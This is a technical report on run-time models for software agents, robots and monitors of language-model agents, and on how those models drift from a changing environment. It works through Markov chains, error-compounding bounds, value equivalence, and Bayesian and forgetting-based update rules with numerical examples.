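# Keeping an agent's run-time model faithful to a changing environment

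## What is a run-time model, and when is it faithful?

A run-time model is a model that an agent, or a monitor attached to the agent, uses while running to predict what will happen. The agent may be a web application, a robot, or a program that lets a language model operate tools. Its environment is everything outside its control that the model has to describe, such as other companies' servers, the friction of a floor or the habits of users. Engineers usually build or train the model before the agent starts work, using data about the environment at that time. If the environment later changes and nobody updates the model, a mismatch grows between them, which is usually called drift.

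### The loop and the model's place in it

An agent of this kind works in a loop. It observes the situation, uses the model to predict the results of possible actions, chooses one, carries it out and observes again. *Self-Adaptive Software Needs Quantitative Verification at Runtime* (Calinescu, Ghezzi and colleagues, 2012) describes a standard version of this loop for self-adaptive software, which reconfigures itself while running. It has four stages (monitor, analyse, plan and execute) that draw on a shared store of knowledge, which includes the model. Robots often use model-predictive control. The robot executes only the first part of the best action sequence it has found, then plans again from new observations (*Agentic Robotics*, 2026). Replanning corrects the robot's estimate of where things are but not its model, so an error in the model can affect the next plan too.

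This report refers repeatedly to three kinds of run-time model. In self-adaptive software, the model is often a Markov chain (defined below) that holds the failure rates of outside services, as in the medical-assistance system that Calinescu and colleagues use as their example. In robotics, it is often a world model, which is learned, usually by a neural network, and predicts how the environment responds to the robot's actions. The third kind is used to monitor a language-model agent from outside. *ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025) learns a Markov chain from recorded runs of an agent and intervenes when the chain gives too low a probability of staying safe. Such a chain has to describe the agent's behaviour as well as its surroundings, so replacing the underlying language model could make the chain as wrong as moving the agent to a different house would.

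In the late 2000s, researchers developed the idea of keeping models in use after a program's release, under the name models@run.time. A workshop series began in 2006, and *Models@run.time*, by Bencomo, Götz and Song, later classified 271 papers on the subject. Researchers in this field came to require a "causal connection", meaning that a change in the running system must change the model, and a change in the model must change the system. *Using Models at Runtime to Address Assurance for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Cheng, Eder and colleagues, 2015) calls the first direction descriptive and the second prescriptive. A program can often maintain the descriptive direction for its own components by looking up its configuration, but it can't look up the state of its environment in the same way. If a supplier's server becomes less reliable, the agent has to infer this from failed requests.

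By 2012, Calinescu and colleagues were describing models "kept alive" at run time by a monitoring component that re-estimates their parameters from observations, for example by Bayesian updating. In *Perpetual Assurances for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2019), Weyns, Bencomo and colleagues argued that the evidence that a system meets its requirements also needs to be renewed throughout the system's life. Robotics has a similar idea, the world model, which *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) traces to the "forward models" of motor control and to Dyna, an early reinforcement-learning system that linked learning, planning and acting through a learned model of what actions do. Later systems such as PlaNet learned their models directly from images.

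### Markov models, abstraction and distance

A Markov chain is a set of states with a fixed probability of moving from each state to each other state. Suppose a program depends on a remote service and checks it once a minute. If the service is up, it is still up a minute later with probability 0.95 and down with probability 0.05. If it is down, it recovers within the minute with probability 0.5. A service that is up now will be up in two minutes with probability 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.5, or about 0.93. The calculation assumes that the next state depends only on the current one, so a service that has been down for an hour has the same chance of recovery as one that failed a moment ago.

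A Markov decision process (MDP) adds actions that affect these probabilities. When the service is down, the program might wait, with a 0.5 chance of recovery, or restart the connection, with a 0.9 chance. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) defines a Markov chain as an MDP with only one available action in each state. An MDP also becomes a Markov chain once the agent has a fixed rule for choosing actions.

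An interval model gives each transition a range of probabilities instead of one number. If a service is up now, its chance of failure per minute is between 0.03 and 0.08, and its chance of recovery is between 0.4 and 0.6, then the probability that it will be up in two minutes is between about 0.88 and 0.96. Engineers who need a safety guarantee use the worst value in the range, as if an adversary chose the probabilities. An ordinary MDP is the special case in which the lower and upper bounds coincide (*Non-parametric Formal Synthesis of Unknown Stochastic Systems*, 2026).

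All of these models describe the world in a small number of states, and the abstraction maps each detailed state of the real system to one of these. For example, "up" and "down" group thousands of different conditions of a server into two states. Wang and Wei build their abstraction from yes-or-no questions. For a household agent, two such questions might be whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen, which gives four possible states. In general, n questions give at most 2ⁿ states.

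The total variation distance between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. Suppose the model predicts a fast reply with probability 0.7, a slow one with 0.2 and none with 0.1, while the true probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The largest difference is for "fast reply" (0.7 against 0.5), so the distance is 0.2. The model's probability for any event concerning the next reply is therefore off by at most 0.2.

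### Specification, assumptions, requirement

Software engineering has a compact way to show why a change in the environment matters even when the software is sound. It goes back to the requirements research of Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, and Calinescu and colleagues write it as

S, D ⊨ R

R is the requirement, a statement about what should happen in the world. S is the specification of what the software does. D contains the assumptions about the environment, and ⊨ means that R follows from S and D together.

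For example, suppose R is that at most one payment in a thousand fails, S is that the program sends each payment and retries once if the first attempt fails, and D is that each attempt fails independently with probability 0.02. A payment then fails with probability 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, so R holds. If the failure rate of an attempt rises to 0.05, a payment fails with probability 0.0025 and R is false. The program has not changed and still satisfies S. The proof of R from S and D is still valid, but D is no longer true.

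If D is false, R is no longer proven but may still be true. At a failure rate of 0.03, a payment fails with probability 0.0009, so the requirement still holds even though the assumption is off by half. It holds up to a failure rate of about 0.032. The tolerable error in D therefore depends on R and on how S uses D, and it is rarely as easy to calculate as it is here.

Calinescu and colleagues list two other ways the argument can fail after release. The program may not satisfy S, or R may not capture what users wanted. Engineers traditionally responded to all three problems with maintenance, taking the software back, changing it, testing it and releasing it again. Self-adaptive software has to respond to changes in D on its own, by finding a new specification S′ that meets R under the changed assumptions D′. It can do so only if its run-time model, which represents D in a form the software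 can use for calculation, reflects the change.

### Four sources of mismatch

Weyns and colleagues classify the uncertainty in such models by whether it lies in the input parameters, the structure of the model, or the context in which the system runs. To keep a model faithful, it helps to distinguish four sources of mismatch, because they need different remedies.

The simplest way for a model to be unfaithful is to have the right form but the wrong parameters, often because they were estimated from little data. For example, two failures in a hundred attempts are compatible with a true failure rate from about 0.2% to 7%. More observations of the same environment will narrow that range.

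More observations do not help when a model is missing states or structure. Physics engines, the simulators many robots rely on, can omit whole mechanisms. *EMPIRIC* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives glue curing, water heating and wind as examples. No setting of friction or mass will make a simulator without heat predict that a kettle boils, so the EMPIRIC agent adds code for the missing mechanism and then estimates its parameters from noisy observations. The model in the payment example could have the same defect. If outages last several minutes, a retry will usually fail when the first attempt did, and a model that treats the two as independent cannot fit both with a single failure rate.

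A model can also be wrong because its states leave out relevant history. Wang and Wei describe a household agent that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. A chain with one state for "stove on, agent elsewhere" gives the same risk after one minute as after nine. This error occurs even though the kitchen has not changed, and more data would only make the estimate of the average risk over those minutes more precise. To correct it, the state must include elapsed time.

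Finally, the environment may actually change. *When to Retrain* (2026) distinguishes abrupt change (a new fraud pattern appearing overnight), gradual change (tastes shifting over weeks) and recurring change (weekdays alternating with weekends). Gradual change is plainer in machinery. *Uncertainty Quantification and Runtime Monitoring Using Environment-Aware Digital Twins* (Woodcock, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) discusses a farm vehicle whose speed controllers were tuned for a particular friction profile. Wear makes the profile outdated, the controllers perform worse, and the motion model used for planning may become invalid.

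The agent itself can cause the environment to change. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) studies settings in which the environment's behaviour depends on both the agent's policy and its own past behaviour, so that the environment adjusts to the agent over time. Retrying failed payments could have this effect if many programs did it at once, because the retries would add load to a service that is already failing. No amount of data collected before the agent started acting can show the agent's effect on the environment.

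The boundary between these sources depends partly on the model. A weekend surge in traffic counts as recurring change for a model with no calendar, but as ordinary behaviour for a model with a state for the day of the week. The first model's bad predictions can therefore also be attributed to missing structure. Both descriptions are right, but they lead to different repairs. An engineer who sees recurring change would re-estimate the parameters every Saturday, while one who sees missing structure would add a state once.

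### Three ways to measure fidelity

A run-time model always differs somewhat from the real system. Woodcock and colleagues point out that sensor readings are noisy and intermittent, numerical solutions are approximate, and no model captures physical reality in full detail. They say that how large the discrepancy must be before one should conclude that a system no longer behaves as intended depends on the system, the model's level of detail and the properties of interest. *World Models* (2026) likewise judges a world model by how well it represents those features of the environment that an agent needs in order to predict and act. Fidelity therefore means how closely the model's predictions match the real system, measured for a stated purpose. Researchers measure it in three main ways.

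One-step prediction compares each forecast with the next observation. This is cheap, and an agent can do it continuously while it works.

Long simulated runs require a more accurate model, because each prediction becomes the input to the next and errors can build up. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the error can grow roughly exponentially with the length of the run if the system's dynamics push nearby states apart. *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models* (Lambert and Pister, 2022) compared the effects of the system, the data and the training method, and found that the system's dynamics had the largest effect on the size and shape of long-run error. The same one-step error may therefore be harmless in one system and serious in another.

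The remaining measure asks whether the model leads the agent to the right decisions, for instance by counting how often it reaches its goal.

A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, showed this on a standard task in which a controller balances a pole on a moving cart. They adjusted only the last layer of a trained model, searching for changes that would lower the controller's reward without worsening the model's one-step predictions. The reward fell from 176 to 98, while the one-step score improved slightly.

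In *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, Singh (2026) found a similar gap without looking for weak points. Singh used three versions of the same kind of world model to steer a dot through two rooms joined by a door. The one-step error is measured relative to a baseline that assumes nothing moves, and each success rate comes from fifty attempts.

| One-step error | Near goals reached | Far goals reached, 50 steps allowed | Far goals reached, 150 steps allowed |
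|---|---|---|---|
| 0.829 | 78% | 54% | 80% |
| 0.410 | 84% | 12% | 14% |
| 0.116 | 94% | 20% | 26% |

For near goals, the models that predicted better also planned better. For far goals, the least accurate model planned best by a wide margin, and with 50 steps allowed, the other two ended up farther from the goal on average than random actions did. Singh notes that those two models also took in three frames of video at a time, while the least accurate one took in one, so accuracy may not be the cause. Still, choosing a model by its one-step error would have been a mistake for planning toward far goals.

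Accuracy over longer simulated runs is not a reliable substitute either, because a large prediction error can be harmless or ruin the plan, depending on what the model gets wrong. Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, built a small grid world in which an agent fetches a key, opens a door and walks to a goal. Twelve numbers describe the world, and half of them are irrelevant to the task. They added noise to an otherwise perfect model, either mainly to the relevant numbers or only to the irrelevant ones, and measured the error over ten-step runs. Two of the models differed by about 1% in total error. The one with errors only in the irrelevant numbers succeeded 97% of the time, as often as the perfect model, while the one with errors mainly in the relevant numbers succeeded 37% of the time.

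Decisions test the planner along with the model, so they shouldn't be the only measure of a model. Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) replaced a robot's learned model with the simulator, which predicts the simulated world perfectly, and let the planner look five steps ahead in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*. Success fell from 92% to 41% as the target moved from five steps away to twenty. With the learned model, success at twenty steps was 40%. An engineer who saw only that figure might try to repair the model, when the fault lay in how the planner scored short runs toward a distant target.

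A model's success on one task is also weak evidence that it will succeed on others. Grimm (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, treats two models as equivalent if, for a given set of policies and value functions, they produce the same results in the calculations a planner uses to value its options. If the set is small, a model much simpler than the environment can be equivalent to it. As the set grows, fewer models qualify, until only a perfect description of the environment is left. Wang and colleagues observed a practical effect of this when they added a second task to their grid world. A previously irrelevant colour marker now determined which of two goals was correct and which was a hazard, and the ranking of the models reversed even though their total error was the same as before.

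## How much does a small model error distort predictions?

In the payment example, the requirement still held when the assumed failure rate was off by half. Other systems have much less room for error. The effect of a wrong number depends on where and how many times it enters the calculation.

### A requirement with a narrow margin

Calinescu and colleagues describe a medical-assistance system that uses three outside services: one analyses a patient's data, one raises an alarm and one changes the patient's drugs. Its Markov chain starts with a request. The patient asks for an alarm directly with probability 0.2, and the system calls the analysis service with probability 0.8. The analysis service fails with probability y. A successful analysis leads to an alarm in 12% of cases, and to a change of drug or no action in the other 88%. The alarm service fails with probability x.

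One requirement is that a call to the analysis service leads to a failed alarm, before the next request, with probability at most 0.005. For this to happen, the analysis has to succeed, its result has to call for an alarm, and the alarm has to fail. The probability is therefore

P = (1 − y) × 0.12 × x

With x = 0.04 and y = 0.0015, P is 0.9985 × 0.12 × 0.04, or about 0.0048, and the system meets the requirement. It fails the requirement once x exceeds 0.005 / (0.9985 × 0.12), or about 0.0417. A rise in the alarm service's failure rate from 4% to 4.2% is therefore enough to violate the requirement, although it changes P by only about 0.0002.

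An error in y hardly matters here. If y doubles, P falls slightly, because a failed analysis raises no alarm. While x stays at 0.04, no value of y can bring P up to the limit. An engineer who wants to protect this requirement should watch the alarm service. Filieri, Tamburrelli and Ghezzi, in *Supporting self-adaptation via quantitative verification and sensitivity analysis at run time*, use this kind of sensitivity analysis to guide how software adapts. They derive the formulas before release, so the running program only has to insert the current failure rates. The conditioning number in ProbGuard, which a later section covers, has a similar purpose.

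The formula also lets the program predict a violation. If alarms that patients requested themselves start to fail, the estimate of x rises, and the program can detect that the requirement for analyses no longer holds. It can then switch to another alarm service.

However, the program would need about 50,000 alarm calls to estimate x with a 95% margin of error as narrow as 0.17 percentage points, and the true rate may change while it collects them. An engineer can instead use an interval model, whose guarantees are covered in a later section.

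### From a one-step error to a long-run error

The path to a failed alarm has few steps, and x enters the formula only once. But many agents have to predict over long runs, where the same wrong probabilities enter at every step. The simulation lemma gives an upper bound on the resulting error. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, credit its first proof to Kearns and Singh in 2002.

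Suppose an agent follows a fixed policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, and receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so later rewards count for less. The value of a state is the expected sum of these discounted rewards. With γ = 0.99, the highest possible value is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. 1/(1 − γ) is called the effective horizon because it indicates roughly how many steps ahead matter.

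Now suppose the model has the rewards right, but in every state its probabilities for the next state are off by a total variation distance of up to ε. Let V(s) be the true value of state s and V̂(s) the value according to the model. Each is the reward now plus the discounted average value of the next state:

V(s) = r(s) + γ × (average of V over the true next states)

V̂(s) = r(s) + γ × (average of V̂ over the model's next states)

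When we subtract one line from the other, the rewards cancel. The difference that remains has two parts:

- The true and the modelled probabilities give different averages of V. They differ by at most ε, and V varies by at most 1/(1 − γ), so the two averages differ by at most ε/(1 − γ).
- V and V̂ have different averages over the model's next states. These differ by at most D, the largest gap between V and V̂ in any state.

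Together, these give D ≤ γε/(1 − γ) + γD. Solving for D gives the classical bound:

D ≤ γε/(1 − γ)²

If the model's rewards are also off, by up to δ per step, the bound grows by δ/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99 and a one-step error of 1%, the classical bound is 99. Values lie between 0 and 100, so this bound rules out almost nothing. For the same case, *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) gives a looser bound of 198, and *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, 2024) gives 200. Jiang's bound has a practical advantage, though, because it uses the average error over the states the policy visits instead of the error in the worst state.

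### The tight bound

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, found that the classical derivation overcounts error because it adds a new 1% at every step, even for the share of probability that is already misplaced. After 200 steps, it counts 200% of the probability as misplaced, although the total cannot exceed 100%.

Their proof tracks how much the true and predicted distributions still overlap. The same argument is easier to picture as a coupling, which means running the real system and the model side by side with linked randomness. A standard fact, which *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) states, is that we can link two distributions so that their samples differ with a probability exactly equal to their total variation distance. If the real system and the model are in the same state now, they therefore stay together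 for another step with probability at least 1 − ε. After t steps, they are still together with probability at least (1 − ε)ᵗ. While they are together, they earn the same reward, and once they separate, their rewards differ by at most 1 per step. Adding up the discounted differences gives

D ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε))

In the worked case this is 100 − 50.25, or about 50. In general, if the classical bound is c times the range of possible values, the tight bound is c/(1 + c) times the range, so it never exceeds the range. The two bounds are close only when the error is small compared with 1 − γ.

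| Discount | One-step error | Classical bound, share of range | Tight bound, share of range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1% | 9% | 8% |
| 0.99 | 0.1% | 10% | 9% |
| 0.99 | 1% | 99% | 50% |
| 0.99 | 5% | 495% | 83% |
| 0.999 | 1% | 999% | 91% |

Lobel and Parr also show that no smaller bound is possible under these assumptions. In their example, the real system stays forever in a state with reward 1, so its value is 100. The model adds a 1% chance per step of moving permanently to a state with reward 0, which lowers the value to 50.25. Conversely, a model that omits a 1% chance per step of permanent breakdown predicts a value of 100 when the true value is about 50.

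These bounds apply to one fixed policy. Lobel and Parr point out that an agent that uses the model to choose a policy can lose twice as much, because the model's estimates may be too low for the best policy and too high for the chosen one. In the worked case, the agent could lose 99.5 out of 100. With a one-step error of 0.1%, it could lose about 18.

### Why errors are said to compound

Researchers often say that the errors of a learned model "compound", but they measure this in different ways. In a run of H steps with no discounting and the same one-step error of 1%, the probability that the model and the real system have diverged after t steps is at most t × 1%, which grows linearly. The error in total reward is at most the sum of these probabilities over the run, 1% × H(H − 1)/2, which grows with the square of the horizon. This bound is 0.45 out of a possible 10 for 10 steps, and 49.5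 out of a possible 100 for 100 steps. The tight version of the bound gives 0.44 and 36.6.

Errors in predicted rewards grow only linearly, because a wrong reward at one step does not change the state the model predicts next. An error of 0.01 per step adds up to at most 0.1 over 10 steps and 1 over 100. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) derives the same two rates for models that predict in a learned internal state.

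The largest possible total reward also grows with H, so the transition error grows linearly as a share of that total. This is the linear growth Jiang describes. Luo and colleagues agree on the mathematics but call the growth quadratic because they measure the error in units of reward.

Error can also grow exponentially when it is measured as a distance, such as the gap between a robot's predicted and actual position. Suppose each prediction adds at most 1 mm of error, and the model multiplies any existing error by up to L at each step. *Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026) gives an upper bound of 1 + L + L² + … + Lᴷ⁻¹ millimetres on the error after K steps. For 50 steps, the bound is about 10 mm if L is 0.9, 50 mm if L is 1, and more than a metre if L is 1.1.

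Real models differ widely in how fast their errors grow. *SmallWorlds* (2025) compared four world models on increasingly long runs. MoSim's error started fairly low but grew exponentially, while the errors of the other three grew much less. A likely reason is that MoSim generates each state from the previous one alone. Slower error growth does not prove that a model is good, however. The paper suggests that the other three may gradually lose information about the particular run and fall back on what they have learned about the dynamics in general.

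### Is the training loss to blame?

Jiang argues that people blame error accumulation too much. The error of almost every method that learns from single transitions grows at least linearly with the horizon, even when the method uses no model. Accumulation alone therefore can't explain why learned models have a worse reputation than model-free methods.

Jiang's explanation is that practitioners often train models to reduce the wrong one-step error. The simulation lemma requires a small total variation distance. In theory, researchers achieve this through maximum likelihood, choosing the model that gives the observed transitions the highest probability. In practice, many models predict a single next state and are trained to reduce the squared distance between that prediction and the observed next state.

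Total variation distance can be large even when squared distance is small. Suppose a model predicts that a ball will land at 1.000 m, and it always lands at 1.001 m. The squared error is tiny, but the total variation distance is 1, its maximum, because the model gives no probability to what actually happens. The lemma then gives no useful bound. The error may still be harmless if nearby states have similar values, which Jiang identifies as a condition under which squared distance is a reasonable loss. That condition fails if the extra millimetre takes the ball over the edge of a table.

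Some theoretical work supports Jiang's view. *Model-based RL as a Minimalist Approach to Horizon-Free and Second-Order Bounds* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) studies agents that fit a model by maximum likelihood and allow for its uncertainty when they plan. When rewards are scaled so that the total for a run lies between 0 and 1, the agents' guaranteed performance hardly depends on the length of the run. This is consistent with the simulation lemma because the lemma takes the one-step error as given, whereas here longer runs also supply more transitions to learn from. However, the result requires that the true model is among the candidates and that its transition probabilities never change, and an agent in a drifting environment can't rely on either condition.

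### Why agents plan over short runs

An agent can limit the effect of model error by keeping its simulated runs short. Janner and colleagues trained agents on many short runs, each starting from a state recorded in the real environment. Each run starts without error and ends before much builds up, and the starting states still cover the whole task. The method needed less real experience than earlier model-based methods and matched the final performance of the best model-free methods. According to Luo and colleagues, such studies keep runs to fewer than about ten steps because the error grows quadratically.

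Taken literally, the first bound that Janner and colleagues derived for such model runs implies that the best length is zero, where the agent does not use the model at all. That bound makes a pessimistic assumption about how quickly the model loses accuracy as the agent's policy moves away from the one that collected the training data. They then measured this rate and found that it was lower for models with more training data. When they used the measured rate in the bound, the best length was above zero, provided the model was accurate enough.

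Short runs also give a planner fewer chances to exploit the model's mistakes. A planner looks for the actions with the best predicted results, and an action may rank first only because the model overestimates its result. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, note that a model can be 99% accurate on average and still fail at one crucial transition, which a policy can then learn to visit repeatedly.

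But a short run predicts nothing beyond its last step, so agents often add an estimate of the last state's value, which may itself be wrong. Another option is to make the model good enough for long runs. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) does this with 100 models instead of the usual handful, and with layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside each network and keeps predictions from growing out of control. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) concludes that several remedies reduce compounding errors but none eliminates them.

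### Errors that do not affect the decision

These bounds all assume the worst about which states the model confuses. In the derivation above, the one-step error matters only because it changes the average of V over the next states. If the model moves probability between two states with the same value, the average stays the same and the error does no harm, however large the total variation distance is.

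In the medical-assistance chain, for example, an engineer could merge "change the drug" and "no action" into one state with probability 0.88, and the probability of a failed alarm after an analysis would still be exactly right. But another requirement limits the chance that any service ever fails, and the merged model would get that chance wrong because the drug service can fail too.

Under Grimm's principle of value equivalence, a model is trained to be right only for the policies and value functions in use. Grimm also calculated how quickly the choice of models narrows as these are added. In a world with ten states and four actions, 360 free numbers describe the transitions. If a model has to be right for four independent policies and five independent value functions, at most 200 remain free. With the same policies and ten independent value functions, none remain free, and only the true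 model qualifies.

Grimm proved that maximum likelihood can miss a value-equivalent model even when one is among the candidates. This is consistent with Jiang's case for maximum likelihood, which assumes that the candidates include the true model. When every candidate is too simple to match the true model, the one that fits the data best overall may fit the important parts badly while fitting the irrelevant parts well.

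A world model with large gaps can still improve an agent's decisions. In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a language-model agent on household tasks in a text-based game. At each step the agent proposed four actions. When it took the most common proposal, it completed 56.9% of the tasks. When a world model predicted the result of each action and a second network estimated the chance of success from there, it completed 66.4%. With real results in place of the predictions, it completed 70.4%. The predictions therefore produced most of the gain that real results did, even though the model exactly predicted only 26% of the observations that revealed objects the agent had not yet seen.

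Training a model to be value equivalent is hard. MuZero, which plays Go, chess and video games, learns a model that predicts rewards, values and its own choice of actions, without having to predict what the board or screen will look like. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) compared these predictions with the truth in three simple environments. They were very accurate over short runs but worsened steadily over longer ones, even for the policy that had collected the training data. They were worse for action sequences that this policy rarely chose. MuZero normally uses its learned policy to guide its search, which kept the search in areas where the model was accurate. Without this guidance, planning with the model failed completely in two of the environments and did much worse than planning with the true model in the third.

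Losses that score only predicted rewards can also favour the wrong model when the environment is random. In an example from Jiang, an agent enters room A or room C with equal probability. Going left earns 1 in room A and nothing in room C, and going right does the reverse. The true model samples a room independently of the recorded run, so its predicted reward is wrong half the time and its average squared error is 1/2. A false model with a single room, where both actions earn 1/2, has an error of 1/4. Training would select the false model, which predicts that the best policy earns 1/2 when it earns 1.

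A model that is value equivalent for the current task may still fail when the task or the policy changes. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) therefore proposes that developers state in advance which policies, value functions and outcomes a model is meant to serve. A full model of the dynamics is more flexible. An agent can reuse it for a new goal by changing only the reward function, as *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) explains.

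A change in the environment degrades a model with a narrow purpose more than a full model. Dann and colleagues consider the extreme case of a model that matches only the value of the best policy. It can be arbitrarily wrong about every other action, so if the environment shifts slightly and one of those actions becomes the best, the model offers no useful guidance. An agent with a full model would have to re-estimate the probabilities that changed, while an agent with a narrower model might also have to learn distinctions between states that it had never needed before.

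## How is a model updated while the agent runs?

The standard way to update a model's transition probabilities is to count transitions. The main weakness is that old counts slow the response to new ones.

### Counting transitions

*Model Evolution by Run-Time Parameter Adaptation* (Epifani, Ghezzi and colleagues, 2009) presents KAMI, a system that keeps the Markov chain of a running web application up to date. Engineers take the chain's initial probabilities from experts or similar systems, and these estimates are seldom correct. KAMI collects data from the running application, updates the probabilities and checks whether the updated chain still meets the requirements. If it does not, the application can reconfigure itself.

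The update is Bayesian, meaning that it combines a prior (what the engineers believed beforehand) with observations to produce a posterior. For a transition probability, the prior consists of a best guess p₀ and a strength n₀, which is the number of imaginary observations behind the guess. If the application then leaves a state n times and takes the transition in question k times, the posterior estimate is

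p = (n₀p₀ + k) / (n₀ + n)

Suppose engineers expect an alarm service to fail in 2% of calls and give this guess the weight of 500 calls. After 1,000 real calls with 40 failures, the estimate is (10 + 40)/1,500, or 3.3%. After 10,000 calls with 400 failures, it is 3.9%, and the initial guess hardly matters. If a state has several possible next states, the program keeps a count for each. The next state in a Markov chain depends only on the current one, so the program can update each state separately with a few additions.

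The prior matters most for rare events. If a robot has never had a catastrophic failure, an estimate based only on past counts gives such a failure a probability of zero. In *Bayesian learning for the robust verification of autonomous robots*, Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues combine prior knowledge with observations to estimate ranges for the rates of both catastrophic failures and ordinary events.

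Counting works well as long as the environment stays the same. But suppose the alarm service has failed in 4% of 10,000 calls, and its failure rate then doubles to 8%. Leaving the prior aside, the average estimate after another m calls is

(400 + 0.08m) / (10,000 + m)

The estimate reaches 6% after another 10,000 calls and 7% after 30,000. In general, moving the estimate halfway to the new value takes as many observations as the model had collected before the change. If calls arrive at a steady pace, a model that has run for a year takes another year to get halfway.

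The posterior also narrows around a wrong failure rate. When the estimate reaches 6%, it is based on 20,000 calls and the posterior's 95% range is about 5.7% to 6.3%, but the service has never had a failure rate in that range.

How much the delay matters depends on the decision. The medical-assistance system in the previous section violates its requirement once the alarm service's failure rate exceeds about 4.17%, and the average estimate passes this limit after only about 450 calls. If another alarm service failed in 5% of calls, the program should switch to it immediately, but it would stay with the worse service for about 3,300 calls, until its estimate for that service exceeded 5%.

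### Forgetting old observations

The usual remedy is to make the model forget. With a sliding window, the program counts only the most recent observations, such as the last 1,000 calls. With exponential discounting, it moves the estimate a fixed fraction of the way towards each new observation:

new estimate = old estimate + (x − old estimate) / M

Here x is 1 if the call failed and 0 if it succeeded, and M is the memory, roughly the number of calls that still have much influence. Discounting requires the program to store only the current estimate, rather than every observation in a window. *Evolving Markov Chains* (2024) uses a rule of this kind to learn a chain from a stream of symbols, making one small update per symbol in the alphabet after each observation. The paper proves that the average of the estimate converges to the true probability, but any single estimate keeps fluctuating because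 the latest observations always influence it.

With a memory of 500 calls, the estimate for the alarm service reaches 6% about 350 calls after the change, instead of 10,000. But the estimate also has more random error. Even if the failure rate stays at 4%, the standard error is about 0.6 percentage points. The medical-assistance system has a margin of only 0.17 points, so the estimate would be above the limit more than a third of the time even though the system meets its requirement.

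| Memory (calls) | Calls to reach 6% after the change | Standard error at a 4% failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70 | 1.4 points |
| 500 | 350 | 0.6 points |
| 2,000 | 1,400 | 0.3 points |
| 25,000 | 17,000 | 0.09 points |

The delay grows in proportion to the memory, but the random error shrinks only with the square root of the memory. Halving the random error therefore makes the delay four times as long. With a memory of 25,000 calls, the estimate is precise enough to check the requirement with 95% confidence, but it takes longer to reach 6% than the plain count did.

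Gradual change leads to the same conflict. Suppose the failure rate rises steadily by one percentage point every 10,000 calls. A long memory makes the estimate lag far behind the true rate, and a short one makes it noisy. The best compromise is a memory of about 2,100 calls, which gives a typical error of about 0.37 points, still more than twice the margin. The drift would have to be about ten times slower to reduce the typical error to 0.17 points. An estimator that also followed the trend could do better, but only while the trend lasted.

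In a fast-changing environment, then, no choice of memory makes up for a narrow margin. Engineers can design the system with a wider margin, for example by choosing a more reliable alarm service. They can also collect observations faster, perhaps by pooling calls from many copies of the program, provided all the copies face the same failure rate.

An adaptive filter changes how strongly it reacts to new observations, so that its estimates stay steady in quiet periods and adjust quickly after a change. In *Lightweight Adaptive Filtering for Efficient Learning and Updating of Probabilistic Models*, Filieri, Grunske and Leva (2015) designed one for the transition probabilities of Markov chains. They note that most earlier methods either needed little computation or coped well with change, but not both, and they designed their filter to do both. But any filter must detect changes from the same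 noisy observations, so adapting helps most when the changes are large. A few hundred calls are enough to distinguish a failure rate of 8% from one of 4%, whereas distinguishing 4.2% from 4% takes tens of thousands.

Neural world models can forget in a similar way, although they have no table of counts to discount. Researchers at Google DeepMind, including Pascanu, Teh and Bornschein, assume that the weights of a network's final layer drift over time. They update these weights with a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a changing quantity through noisy measurements, and a coefficient sets how much the model forgets. *Adaptive, Robust and Scalable Bayesian Filtering for Online Learning* (2025) develops filters that adapt to change, resist outliers and scale to the many weights of a neural network. Adapting to change while resisting outliers is hard because one faulty sensor reading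 looks the same as the first observation after a real change.

### Intervals that can widen

A single estimate doesn't show how much data supports it, or whether recent data contradict it. Suilen, Parker and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*, learn an interval for each transition instead. Each interval has a lower bound a, an upper bound b, and two prior strengths: a weak one, s, and a strong one, S. After N observations with k transitions of the relevant kind, and as long as the data agree with the intervals, the new bounds are

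a′ = (S·a + k) / (S + N)

b′ = (S·b + k) / (S + N)

This method applies the earlier counting rule to each end of the interval. If the observed frequency lies above the interval, the weak strength s replaces S in the formula for the upper bound. The upper bound then moves further towards the data than the lower bound does, which can widen the interval. If the frequency lies below the interval, s replaces S in the formula for the lower bound instead, with the same effect.

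For example, suppose a call can fail, get a slow reply or get a fast one. The interval for failure is 3% to 5%, with strengths of 500 and 2,000. If 20 of the next 500 calls fail, the data agree with the interval, which narrows to 3.2% to 4.8%. If 40 fail, while slow and fast replies stay within their own intervals, the interval for failure becomes 4.0% to 6.5%, which is wider than before even though it is based on more data.

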